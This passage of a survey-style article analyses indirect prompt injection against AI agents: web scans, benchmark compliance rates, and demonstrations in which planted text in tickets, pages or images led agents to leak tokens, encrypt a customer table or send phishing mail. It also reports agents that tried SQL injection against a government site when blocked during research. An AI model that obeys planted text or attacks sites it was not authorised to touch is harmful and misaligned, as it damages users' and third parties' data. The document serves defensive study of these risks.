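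The article itself opens with an instruction asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A survey that counted every instruction aimed at an AI would include this one.

### Google's scan and the companies' smaller collections

In 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a scan of Common Crawl. Google searched for well-known prompt injection phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage looked out of place in its document, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles.

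The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and notes asking AI tools to add context to their summaries for readers. Some sites tried to keep agents away, and one of them lured agents to a page that sends endless text, to waste their time. Google also found a number of sites with commands to delete all the files on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant. It thought the command it showed was unlikely to work, and it attributed most of what it saw to individual site owners experimenting or playing pranks.

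Google's report describes attempted attacks, and Google said it saw no significant amount of advanced ones. The report doesn't support the claim in AI News's coverage of it (2026) that public web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found a 32% rise in malicious text between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33, for example, which would be too few to be much evidence of a trend.

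In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases. In one, the visible text on a page includes a request to delete a folder whose name suggests it may hold backups. In another, a comment in the page's source contains an instruction for the agent to open the site's administration page as part of a supposed security assessment. Sewani considers this an attempt to get an agent with a login into a restricted area. But ordinary visitors usually can't add comments to a page's source, so the site's owner may well have written it, in which case it could equally be a trap for badly behaved bots.

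Sewani's first case has a similar problem. He classifies it as theft of an API key (a password that programs use), but the text also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the hidden string that players have to find, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

Sewani thinks the same wording on several sites points to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but say their data doesn't show coordination. People often copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other, so shared wording is weak evidence of a shared author. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

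Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two operations that look like deliberate crime. One used a fake documentation site for a piece of Python software to tell agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The other used an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, to tell models to rank the imitation as the official site. Neither operation tried to damage a database or overload a server.

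Zscaler traced the first site to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The account's ten repositories linked to similar pages. The scammers also filled the first site with search keywords so that agents looking for the software would find it. The earlier figure of one page in 124,000 gives the odds for a page picked at random, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that finds pages by searching for a topic.

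### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Sewani all searched for known phrases, so they probably all miss the same things. Such searches don't catch text in images, text in languages the list doesn't cover, or instructions worded in a new way. A site can also show planted text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media because it skips pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

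The search method also affects which kinds of planted text seem typical. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of instances directly tell the model to drop its current task, and conclude that defenders should look for such orders first. But many of their search phrases were themselves such orders, so the search would probably have missed a comment that politely asks an AI to look something up. Such a comment could be just as effective.

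The five reports also share some material, so adding up the companies' cases would count some pages twice. A page asking for $5,000 through PayPal appears in both Unit 42's article and Sewani's, and a fake running-shoe shop from Unit 42's article is on Zscaler's list. The cabbage text appears in both the academic survey and Unit 42's article.

Even a more complete search wouldn't show how the injected text affects agents, because a crawler's copy of a page doesn't record which agents read it, whether their software passed the text on, or what they did next. Khodayari and colleagues separately tested a sample of the text on models in 5,200 controlled trials, but the models only had to summarise pages and had no access to a database or shell. Zscaler gave its test agents a payment tool in a sandbox, and 4 of 26 models paid for the fake licence.

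The closest thing to evidence of a real loss is that the cryptocurrency wallet on Zscaler's first site had received payments. But those payments were larger than the price of the licence, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

### Does any of the text target someone else's site?

None of the five reports sorts its cases by whose system would be hit, but the examples they print suggest that destructive injections mostly threaten whoever sent the agent. Unit 42's hidden line refers to "your database", and the text Google found would erase the user's files. The table-dropping commands in Khodayari and colleagues' paper contain no web address, so they would run on whatever database the agent was connected to, usually its operator's.

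Other texts send agents to a different site. One honeypot in the academic survey tells the agent to request a page from a named server and include its model name and the answer to a sum in the web address. An attack on a third-party site would work the same way, but whoever set up this honeypot presumably runs the server, or has its owner's agreement, and wants to receive the requests.

The payment scams also involve a third party, such as PayPal or Stripe, but they use its service in the normal way, and the user loses the money. Another page, obviously a joke, has instructions for AI not to train on a song and instead to play it several billion times on every streaming service. It is the only printed example that, taken literally, calls for a flood of requests to companies unrelated to the page.

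None of the printed examples is an instruction to send a database command to a named site that belongs to someone else. But Khodayari and colleagues print only about two dozen texts, and they leave the host pages' addresses out of their public data to protect site owners, so readers can't tell whether a web address in a planted text belongs to the host page's owner or to someone else. Anyone seriously trying to overload another person's site would also have good reason to avoid the well-known phrases, because filters check for them too.

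## How often models and agents obey planted text in controlled trials

In published trials, models and agents obeyed planted text anywhere from 0% to more than 80% of the time. Rates for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ranged from about 1% to 58%. The rate depends largely on who wrote the planted text, what the agent was doing, and what the researchers counted as a successful attack.

### Summaries of real pages

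Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted texts they had found on the live web. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked all 5,200 answers by hand. A model counted as obeying if it followed the planted text instead of summarising the page. This happened in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Format | What the model receives | Obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
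| Plain text | The page's words without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source plus the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text probably does worst because it lacks the clues that a sentence is out of place, such as its position in a comment or a font size of zero.

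The last column complicates this explanation. HTML and raw responses are long, and some models failed because the page didn't fit in their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against reading the low rates as resistance. But the failures don't explain most of the gap, since leaving them out raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and snapshots had the same low rate with few failures. A bigger problem may be that no format contains everything. Text in a server's header, for example, reaches the model only in the raw response. The trials used the same 100 texts for all four formats, so in some trials the planted text may not have reached the model.

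Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), obeyed most often. On plain text, they obeyed in 8% of trials (about 24 of 300), compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for larger models. The small models pointed out the attack in 4.8% of trials, compared with 25.1% for the closed-source models. In six trials, the model recognised the injection but still complied, for example by switching to German.

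The models in these trials had no tools, so a planted command to drop a table could at most change the wording of a summary. The trials therefore can't show whether an agent would run a database query. They could overstate how often agents would obey, since a model that prints random numbers when a page tells it to might still refuse to delete a table, which is obviously harmful. They could also understate it, because an agent with tools works through many steps and could go wrong at any of them.

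### Real attacks on agents with tools

A later experiment also used planted text from real sites, but gave the models tools. On GitHub, AI agents read proposed code changes and bug reports, which anyone with an account can write. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found 43 attacks there, all in comments that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display. They replayed each attack on five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

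Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted, such as one that labels new bug reports. It could ask to run a shell command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. The tools were mocks that recorded each request without carrying it out. The researchers then ran every item again without the hidden text. They counted an action as compliance only if the model didn't also take it in this second run.

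Four of the five models never obeyed. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, obeyed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). In one case it called a web address belonging to the attacker, and in another it tried to send details of the machine it was supposedly running on to the attacker's server. With real tools, a planted instruction would have made the agent contact an outside site, though one the attacker owned.

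The zeros are weaker evidence than they may seem. A model that obeys 5% of such attacks would still have about a one in nine chance of obeying none of 43. Eleven of the attacks came from a single account, so the test probably covered fewer than 43 distinct attacks.

In some runs, the attack failed because the model gave no answer, which also left the bug report unlabeled. This happened in 22 of Claude Opus 5.5's 43 runs and in 16 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Opus also refused 6 of the items after the researchers had removed the hidden text, so something in the visible text probably triggered those refusals.

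Small models are cheap and fast, so they are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new bug report. Nakibly and Babo point out that the most vulnerable model they tested is therefore likely to be used for this job.

### Attacks written for a test

Attack success rates can be low even when attackers can try again after a failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts (about 60 successes), and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600.

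The competition counted an attack as successful only if it passed every judge that applied. One judge checked whether the agent had used its tools as the attacker wanted, and another applied further criteria. About 16% of attack attempts on Gemini passed the first judge, but only about half of those also met the further criteria. The 16% figure is more useful to the owner of a site that receives such a request, because the request arrives whether or not the attack meets the other criteria.

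*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, found higher rates. On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, and in 15.4% by a rule-based check. Attacks could also disrupt an agent without achieving their goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in only 8.4% of runs, but its score on the user's tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 obeyed planted text more often (26.3%) than the smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%), the reverse of the pattern in the summarising trials. A weak model may be easier to fool but less able to carry out the attacker's instructions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gives a related explanation for the relatively low rate of OSS-120B, an open model. The model sometimes missed the planted text because it could take in too little of its material.

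In that platform's tests on legal work, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the planted text 9.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 obeyed it 58.1% of the time, each running in its own maker's agent software. The attacks included sending a confidential email to the wrong person and adding a damaging admission to a court filing. Attacks that called for openly harmful messages or discriminatory profiling worked less often.

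*Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files of software projects, then asked coding agents to do routine jobs. When the job was to run the project's tests, GPT-5.4 obeyed the instructions 51.3% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 11.8% of the time in OpenCode, another coding agent. Both agents used the same model, so the software around it must have caused much of the difference. Each rate comes from about 40 runs, enough to show a gap that large.

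The wording of the user's request may also matter. When users asked Codex to prepare a project for work, the rate at which GPT-5.4 obeyed the planted text ranged from 17.5% for a terse request to 37.5% for a vague one with typing errors. The difference is only about eight runs, so chance could explain part of it.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, distinguishes between agents that start to follow planted text and agents that achieve the attacker's goal. An agent might open an account's settings page because of instructions planted in a comment, then get lost or return to the user's task. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) quotes success rates of 16% to 86% from WASP without saying which of the two they measure, so the range can't be taken as the share of completed attacks.

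How much this distinction matters to a third-party site depends on the harm. If an agent starts to delete a record and gives up, nothing is deleted, but if it gives up after 40 of 100 slow searches, the database has still had to run those 40.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested two web agents, Browser-use and Agent-E. They first put a simple attack on Pastebin, a site where anyone can publish text, and it could make agents reveal private information or abandon the user's goal. When the researchers then marked outside content as data and added a warning to the agents' instructions, the agents rejected most simple attacks.

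The main experiment used plan injection, in which the attacker changes an agent's stored plan for its task. In one example, a user asks for a recipe for paneer butter masala. The attacker adds steps that tell the agent to find a restaurant that serves the dish and enter the user's address on the attacker's website. Plan injection worked up to three times as often as comparable prompt-based attacks, and its success rate reached 94.7% on opinion questions.

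The attacker in this experiment could change the agent's stored memory or plan but not the pages its browser displayed, so those figures aren't compliance rates for planted text. Someone who comments on a blog can change what the page displays, but could alter a stored plan only by getting the agent to copy their text into it.

Planted text on web pages probably works better when the steps it adds fit the user's task. Unrelated steps usually failed against Agent-E, because its planner compared them with the original request, while steps that looked like a natural continuation succeeded much more often. GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar tendency in Nakibly and Babo's trials, where its normal job included adding labels. It followed four of the eight attacks that tried to influence its verdict on an item, for example by having it add a false label, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets.

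This suggests that a request to look up an author in a library catalogue would succeed more often than a command to delete a database, especially if the user's task is about books. None of these trials tested that comparison. But nearly all the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found is an open instruction to the model to drop its task, so the low rates for real planted text may underestimate how often models would obey a better-disguised request.

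### Where the 50% to 80% figure comes from

Chu says that Maloyan and colleagues tested coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and found attack success rates of 50% to 80%. The source appears to be *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* by Maloyan and Namiot (2026). But that paper reviews 78 earlier studies and reports attack rates from other people's experiments. The 50% to 80% range doesn't appear in it.

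The closest figure in the review is a success rate of 41% to 84%, from *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). That study tested 314 attacks on Cursor, running in its automatic mode, in each of five software projects. Between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The review's range compares types of attack, from 41% for attempts to keep long-term access to a machine to 84% for data theft.

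According to Maloyan and Namiot, the attacker in this study put the instructions in a rules file, which tells a coding agent how to work on a project. An agent is supposed to follow its rules file but only read a web page. The results are also from 2025 and cover only one product's automatic mode, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would obey a stranger's comment on a website.

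Papers can also differ in the rates they quote from older benchmarks. Chu reports success rates above 60% across leading models for InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench together. Maloyan and Namiot give a maximum of 47% for InjecAgent and 84.3% for Agent Security Bench.

### One model, five rates

GPT-5.4 appears in several of these tests, which makes it possible to compare them without also comparing different models.

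| Test | The agent's task | Planted text | Rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Summarise a page | Found on live sites | At most 1.3% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, in OpenCode | Run a project's tests | Written for the test | 11.8% |
| *INFUSE* | Various tasks | Written for the test | 12.6% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, in Codex | Run a project's tests | Written for the test | 51.3% |
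| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Legal work | Written for the test | 58.1% |

The first rate is an upper limit. The two closed-source models in the summarising trials, one of which was GPT-5.4, obeyed the planted text in a combined 5 of 800 runs, so GPT-5.4 obeyed it in at most 5 of its 400.

The highest rate is more than 40 times the lowest, and the age of the model can't explain the difference. Much of the gap probably depends on who wrote the text. People who put "ignore all previous instructions" on their websites mostly copied a familiar phrase without a particular agent in mind. Researchers who write a test know the agent's task and tools, so they can tailor the attack to them. Real attackers sometimes do this too. About one in five of the GitHub attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first.

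An attacker with access to a model can search automatically for the input that works best. Chu describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues imperceptibly changed less than 5% of a page's pixels, and 67% of the time this misled agents that read pages as images. The attacker needs access to the inner workings of the target model or a similar model to practise on, and must also control an image on the page, so a commenter who can post only text can't use this attack.

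Newer models tend to resist better than their direct predecessors, but not always by much. GPT-5.4 obeyed about half as often as GPT-5 in *INFUSE*, but in the legal tests the rate fell only from 66.2% for GPT-5.2 to 58.1% for GPT-5.4. A recent model can still do worse than a much older one. In *INFUSE*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had a rate of 41.9%, compared with 33.8% for GPT-4o mini.

A compliance rate therefore measures how often a model obeys planted text in a particular harness, on a particular task and against a particular set of attacks. Without those details, readers can't use the rate to predict what the same model will do elsewhere.

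### From 1% to 63%

A low rate per attempt can still lead to a high chance of success over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%, and it rises to 95% with 300 attempts.

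Real attack attempts are seldom independent of one another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model. The figures come from tests that used a tool from the security company Gray Swan to attack the model as a coding agent.

| Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
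|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

After 10 attempts, the reported rate is close to what the formula predicts, but after 100 it is far below. This is probably because the easy attacks succeed within the first few attempts, while the much harder ones keep failing however often the attacker tries.

An average success rate of 1% across 100 planted texts tested on one model can mean that each text works 1% of the time, or that one always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed text but is certain to succeed by trying all 100.

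Agents that share a model and a harness are likely to react to the same text in similar ways, so an attacker may learn little more from 100 visits by the same kind of agent than from one. But an attacker who can see which attempts fail can improve the text, and the chance of success may then grow faster than the formula predicts. Someone who comments on another person's blog usually can't see whether an agent obeyed, but could test the text on a similar agent before posting it.

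The chance of at least one success matters most for an attack that only has to work once, such as deleting a table, but overloading a site depends more on how many agents obey at the same time. In the earlier example of a site with 50 database connections, 10,000 agents an hour read the planted text and 1% obeyed. If each agent's response is independent of the others, about 100 obey each hour. But if they all run the same model in the same harness, the text might instead have a 1% chance of working on all of them. Usually nothing would happen, but occasionally all 10,000 would obey, and a single 30-second query from each would overload the site.

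### No measure of harm to another site

None of these trials measured the effect on a third-party site. Khodayari and colleagues counted altered summaries, and Nakibly and Babo recorded requests that their mock tools never sent. The other tests counted actions or completed attacks rather than server load. Some other benchmark may measure this effect.

To measure the harm to a third-party site, a benchmark would need a copy of a site with a working database and a simulated stream of ordinary visitors. Researchers could have an agent read planted text on a second site and measure how long visitors to the copy wait. Each trial would need to run long enough to show whether the agent repeats its query, since repeated queries can overload a site even when few agents obey. Nakibly and Babo recorded only one response per item, which shows whether a model would begin an attack but not how many requests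 it would send. Chu's survey found a related gap, since none of the benchmarks it covers tests attacks that take effect in a later session.

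## Demonstrations against systems connected to a database

Researchers have shown several times that text stored in a database can lead an agent to expose private records, change them, or make them unusable. They built the test systems themselves, and the database always belonged to the agent's operator. Unlike the summarising trials, these demonstrations end with an executed query, but they don't show what an agent could do to someone else's site.

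### The first study of prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) coined the term prompt-to-SQL injection in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They studied websites with a chatbot that answers questions using the site's database. A developer could build such a chatbot in a few lines of code with LangChain, a library that connects language models to other programs.

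Suppose a visitor to a jobs site asks for the best-paid jobs in London. LangChain sends the model the question and a description of the tables, and the model writes a SQL query. LangChain then stops the model, which would otherwise make up the results, and runs the query. It adds the returned rows to the text and has the model write the answer.

The team built such a site and tried seven attacks on it with GPT-3.5, running each one 30 times. Three were direct requests to delete a table, change a user's phone number, and list every user's details. The chatbot always complied, since LangChain's standard instructions didn't prohibit any of these actions. The team then added instructions that forbade changes to the data or limited users to their own records. These stopped some simple attempts, but the team found messages that bypassed both restrictions every time.

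In all five of those attacks, the attacker types directly into the chatbot. In the other two, the attacker puts text in a job advertisement, and the model reads it when another user asks about jobs. One of these made the chatbot say there were no job advertisements. This attack worked every time on a chatbot limited to one query per question, and 60% of the time on an agent that could run several. The paper calls this a denial of service, although the database kept working.

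The other planted text made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account. The agent then answered the original question as if nothing had happened. This attack took more than one query, so it worked only on the agent, where it succeeded in every run.

This was the only one of the seven attacks in which one person's text led to a harmful query during another person's session. It was also the hardest to repeat on other models. The team tested six other models, but two couldn't run the agent reliably. GPT-4 resisted this attack but none of the other attacks. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address, but then either mentioned the change in their answers or kept sending updates without answering.

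The team gave the chatbot's login full permissions on every table to test how well the model could protect the data by itself. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence of how exposed ordinary websites were in 2023.

### Four defences and their cost

Pedro and colleagues also proposed four defences and tested them by repeating the seven attacks on an online bookshop with about 212,000 books and two million reviews.

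| Defence | How it works | Attacks stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The chatbot's login can only read | 4 of 7 | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | Software limits each query to rows the user may see | 2 of 7 | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | The model receives the user's own data before the first question | 2 of 7 | 0.7 milliseconds |
| A second model | It checks query results for planted instructions | 2 of 7 | About 0.4 seconds |

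Together, the defences stopped all seven attacks. Only the second model stopped the false answer, since that attack needs no forbidden query. This model slowed answers by 8% to 20%, and planted text could fool it too. Preloading takes up space in the model's input, so it becomes expensive for users with a lot of data. The team tested the defences only on the attacks they were designed to stop, so they may not stop all new ones.

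Prompt-to-SQL attacks get around parameterised queries, but database permissions can still limit them. In the bookshop test, a read-only login stopped every attack that tried to change stored data. The claim by Chhabra and colleagues that these attacks get around standard database security measures is therefore too broad.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, agents that ran several queries were the more advanced option, and some models couldn't run them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a typical SQL agent that chooses among several databases, writes Python code to analyse the results, and revises its queries and code until the results are satisfactory. Other agents can also call it, so a person may not read its answers.

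Pedro and colleagues thought PaLM 2 and Llama 2 failed to complete the email attack because they had trouble following complex instructions, not because they detected the attack. A current model would be more likely to be able to follow such instructions, but also more likely to have been trained to resist planted text. The 2023 success rates are therefore a poor guide to current models.

Developers could avoid much of the problem by letting the agent run only prewritten queries. But as *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out, they would then have to predict all the data that future tasks might need. Most people connect an agent to a database so that they can ask questions nobody has planned for.

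### Pandora and the order of events

In 2025, Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, described Pandora, a prototype built at the security company Trend Micro. Pandora answers questions from a sample database that contains both customers' own records and restricted data about employees. It works in four steps:

1. A model classifies the user's question to decide how to handle it.
2. A model turns the question into a SQL query.
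3. Ordinary software runs the query.
4. A model summarises the resulting rows for the user.

Park attacked this sequence at two points. In the first attack, a logged-in customer typed a series of made-up questions and answers suggesting that the restricted tables contained the customer's own data. This bypassed the instructions in the first two steps and exposed employee records. The attacker was the user, as in most of Pedro and colleagues' attacks.

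The second attack used text that a customer could plant in a field for feedback or delivery instructions. A customer service employee then asked for that customer's purchases. The planted text reached the model only at the fourth step, after the query had run. Instead of writing a summary, the model wrote and sent other staff an email that looked like an internal security notice but contained a malicious link.

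The planted text caused a phishing email, not a harmful query. Park notes that such text can influence later queries if the system takes further actions after it retrieves the data. An agent working in a loop routinely does this, unlike a fixed sequence that ends with a summary.

In a variation, Park put the text in a store that searches by meaning. The same text could then come up for many users whose searches resembled the title the attacker had chosen.

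Pandora's login could read tables that its customers weren't supposed to see, and only the model's instructions kept customers out of them. Park doesn't mention anyone having to approve a query or an email. Pandora was a prototype, so there was no product to fix.

### A read-only server that could write

In November 2024, Anthropic released an MCP server that let agents read PostgreSQL databases, meant as an example for developers. The server ran each request inside a read-only transaction to prevent any changes to the data. But it accepted several commands in one request, and some of them could run outside that transaction.

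Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a single request could delete every table. Requests also shared database connections, so one request could leave behind a setting that made almost every later query on the same connection fail, including other people's. A login without write permission would have prevented the deletion but not the failed queries. Datadog's patch allows only one command per request and closes the connection afterwards.

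In Datadog's example, a chatbot user types the harmful request. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* (2026), published by TrendAI, Trend Micro's newer name for its AI research, used planted text instead. The researchers simulated a company whose agent read customers' support tickets and replied in comments that the customers could see. With its login, the agent could also read a table of access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords.

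The researchers submitted a ticket worded like an internal procedure. In response, the agent read the tokens and copied them into a comment on the ticket, where the attacker could see them. This took two database calls, and TrendAI doesn't mention anyone approving them.

The set-up is a little odd because the agent was meant to post comments in a database that it supposedly couldn't change. A company that wanted an agent to do this job would have to let it write to the comments table, and the same ticket might then work even if the server had no flaw.

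A researcher reported the flaw in the server eight days after its release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 but archived the project the same day, and the versions people downloaded stayed vulnerable. One of them still had about 21,000 downloads a week when Datadog published its article that August. On 28 January 2026, TrendAI reported another vulnerable version, hosted by the software company Docker, which confirmed the flaw two days later and then removed the file.

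That file had more than 100,000 downloads. Park writes in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that it ended up in countless production systems, but the download count can't show this, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly and some people only wanted to try it out. The count also doesn't show how many of the agents read text from strangers.

Park calls this kind of attack "return-to-tool", meaning that planted text makes an agent use its authorised tools against whoever it serves. He presents it as a new class, but Pedro and colleagues had already demonstrated in 2023 an attack that fits his definition, which changed an email address.

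Another product, Postgres MCP Pro, has had the same kind of problem as Anthropic's server. The news site Forkast reported a way around Postgres MCP Pro's safety controls before a patch was available.

### An encrypted customer table

TrendAI's next demonstration did not rely on a flaw in the database software. In it, an agent ran on a schedule, read the latest support ticket and gave it a priority. The agent had permission to write to the database, and no person checked its work. Anyone could submit a ticket through the company's public form.

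The planted ticket made the agent encrypt every email address in the customer table. The agent then set the ticket's priority and reported only the priority. On a real site, customers could no longer log in with their email address or reset their password, and messages to them would fail. The company might recover the encryption key from the database's log of changes, but PostgreSQL doesn't archive that log by default, so a busy server may overwrite it within hours.

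Of these demonstrations, this one comes closest to disabling a website. The agent damaged the same site that had accepted the planted text, but only because the site's owner ran it.

The main run used GPT-4o in OpenCode. The researchers reproduced the attack with five other models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with two other kinds of agent software. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket before one worked reliably, and they don't report how many attempts failed, so the compliance rate is unknown.

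The agent also had far more access than its job required. It needed to change only one column of the tickets table to set priorities, but it could also rewrite customer records and install an encryption extension. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* lists several controls that would have blocked the attack, such as a filter that allows only the commands the job needs.

A third test used a passport check like those banks carry out. Software turned an image of a passport into text, and an agent entered the details in a database. Hidden text in the image led the agent to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, which the attacker could view. The hidden text didn't name a tool, so the agent had to work out which one to use.

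TrendAI tried 200 versions of this text on each of 13 models. Part I says the researchers reproduced the attack across all 13. Part II says only that most of the companies tested had at least one model that fully or partly complied with at least one version. That could be true even if the attack failed in nearly all of the 2,600 runs.

### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, a team at General Analysis showed how a support ticket could expose private data through the MCP server of Supabase, a company that provides PostgreSQL databases to developers. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by a customer, contains an instruction to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket. If the agent follows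 the instruction, the customer can read the tokens.

The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each login can see. But the agent used an administrative login exempt from those rules, so it could read the private table and write to the ticket. This did not require a flaw in PostgreSQL or the MCP server.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. Users usually have to connect several tools before an agent has all three, but Supabase's server provided them by itself. In read-only mode, the agent couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. Supabase's documentation already recommended that mode, but Willison thought it should warn about the attack much more clearly.

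In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepted the main point that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can expose private data. But it said that no customer had reported a leak through its MCP server, and that the problem affects any tool a model can call repeatedly. It also denied that the server bypasses row-level security. This is narrowly correct because the database still enforced its rules, but the agent's login was exempt from them. Supabase acknowledged that the login had higher privileges in this case.

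Supabase says that programs such as Cursor usually ask the user to approve each tool call, but warns that users get tired of checking. Neither Supabase nor Willison says whether anyone approved the calls in the demonstration. A developer who asked only for a list of tickets and then saw a request to read a table of tokens would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

Supabase had also added warnings around query results against following any instructions in them, and had experimented with using models to look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company's main advice was to give agents a test copy of the data rather than access to live data.

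A later version of Supabase's documentation describes a read-only mode that uses a read-only database login. This is stronger than the approach in Anthropic's server because the database blocks changes even if a command escapes the transaction. But users have to switch the mode on, and the mode doesn't stop a model from revealing private data in its answers.

### What carries over to another site

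A model receives a web page in much the same way as a support ticket, so these demonstrations are evidence that a model can follow instructions on a web page and write a harmful query.

Tickets do give the attacker some advantages. The agent's job is to read every ticket, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a suitable task. The agent is also supposed to act on the request in a ticket, whereas few users want their agent to act on a comment under a book review.

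An agent can also write the right query more easily for its operator's own database. LangChain gave the model a description of the tables, and the text in the Supabase demonstration named the table to read. On another site, an agent can write valid SQL but may not know the table names. It could find them if the site publishes its database structure, as open-data services often do, or if error messages reveal it.

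In every demonstration, the connected software already had a working login for the target database, but that login doesn't work on other companies' databases. Anthropic's server, for example, connects only to the database that the operator chose when setting it up. If an agent follows planted text and sends this server a command meant to delete a table on another company's site, any damage will be to the operator's own data. An agent with a shell could try to connect to the other company's database directly, but it would need the address and a password. Many companies also block connections to their databases from the public internet, so the attempt might fail before the agent could enter a password.

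*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight kinds of attack in which a model passes an attacker's input to another part of a web application. It finds that the weakness usually comes from another component that trusts the model's output, rather than from the model itself.

The operator's own system often deliberately includes a database tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes. On another site, the agent would need a public query interface or an application with a SQL injection flaw. A public interface normally allows only reading, so an agent could send it slow queries but couldn't encrypt a customer table.

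Attacks that use web requests are easier to extend to third-party sites than attacks that use SQL, because many sites accept web requests without a login. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle to see whether an attacker could make its agent send unrestricted requests from the application's server. They tried five scenarios on seven models and found large differences in how easily an attacker could manipulate each model. They did not measure how a site receiving the requests would handle them.

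The demonstrations therefore provide the most evidence about the harms that are hardest to cause on another site, such as deleted, encrypted or stolen records. They provide little evidence about slow searches and floods of requests, which need no special access. The main exception is an agent whose operator has a login for someone else's database, such as a contractor's agent that maintains a client's shop. Planted text could then have the same effects as in these demonstrations, but the client would suffer the damage.

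## Recorded incidents on live sites and databases

No public report up to December 2026 confirms that text planted on a web page made an AI agent damage a third-party site. Agents attacked many live sites that year, and a few of the attacks succeeded, but the idea for nearly all these attacks seems to have come from the agent itself, other agents, or the people testing it. Most of the known cases come from training and testing by AI companies and researchers, so they are weak evidence about the agents that ordinary people use.

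### Failed searches that turned into attacks

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published two reports in autumn 2026 on agents that tried to hack public data services while looking up ordinary facts.

On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*. Transluce thinks they were working on a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web research, about school counsellors and race-related bullying. When the site's security measures hindered them, the agents tried a SQL injection, which failed. In the 40 seconds before the attempt, they had sent a series of requests with unusual state IDs. Transluce told the department on 25 September, and the department later confirmed that the activity had no impact.

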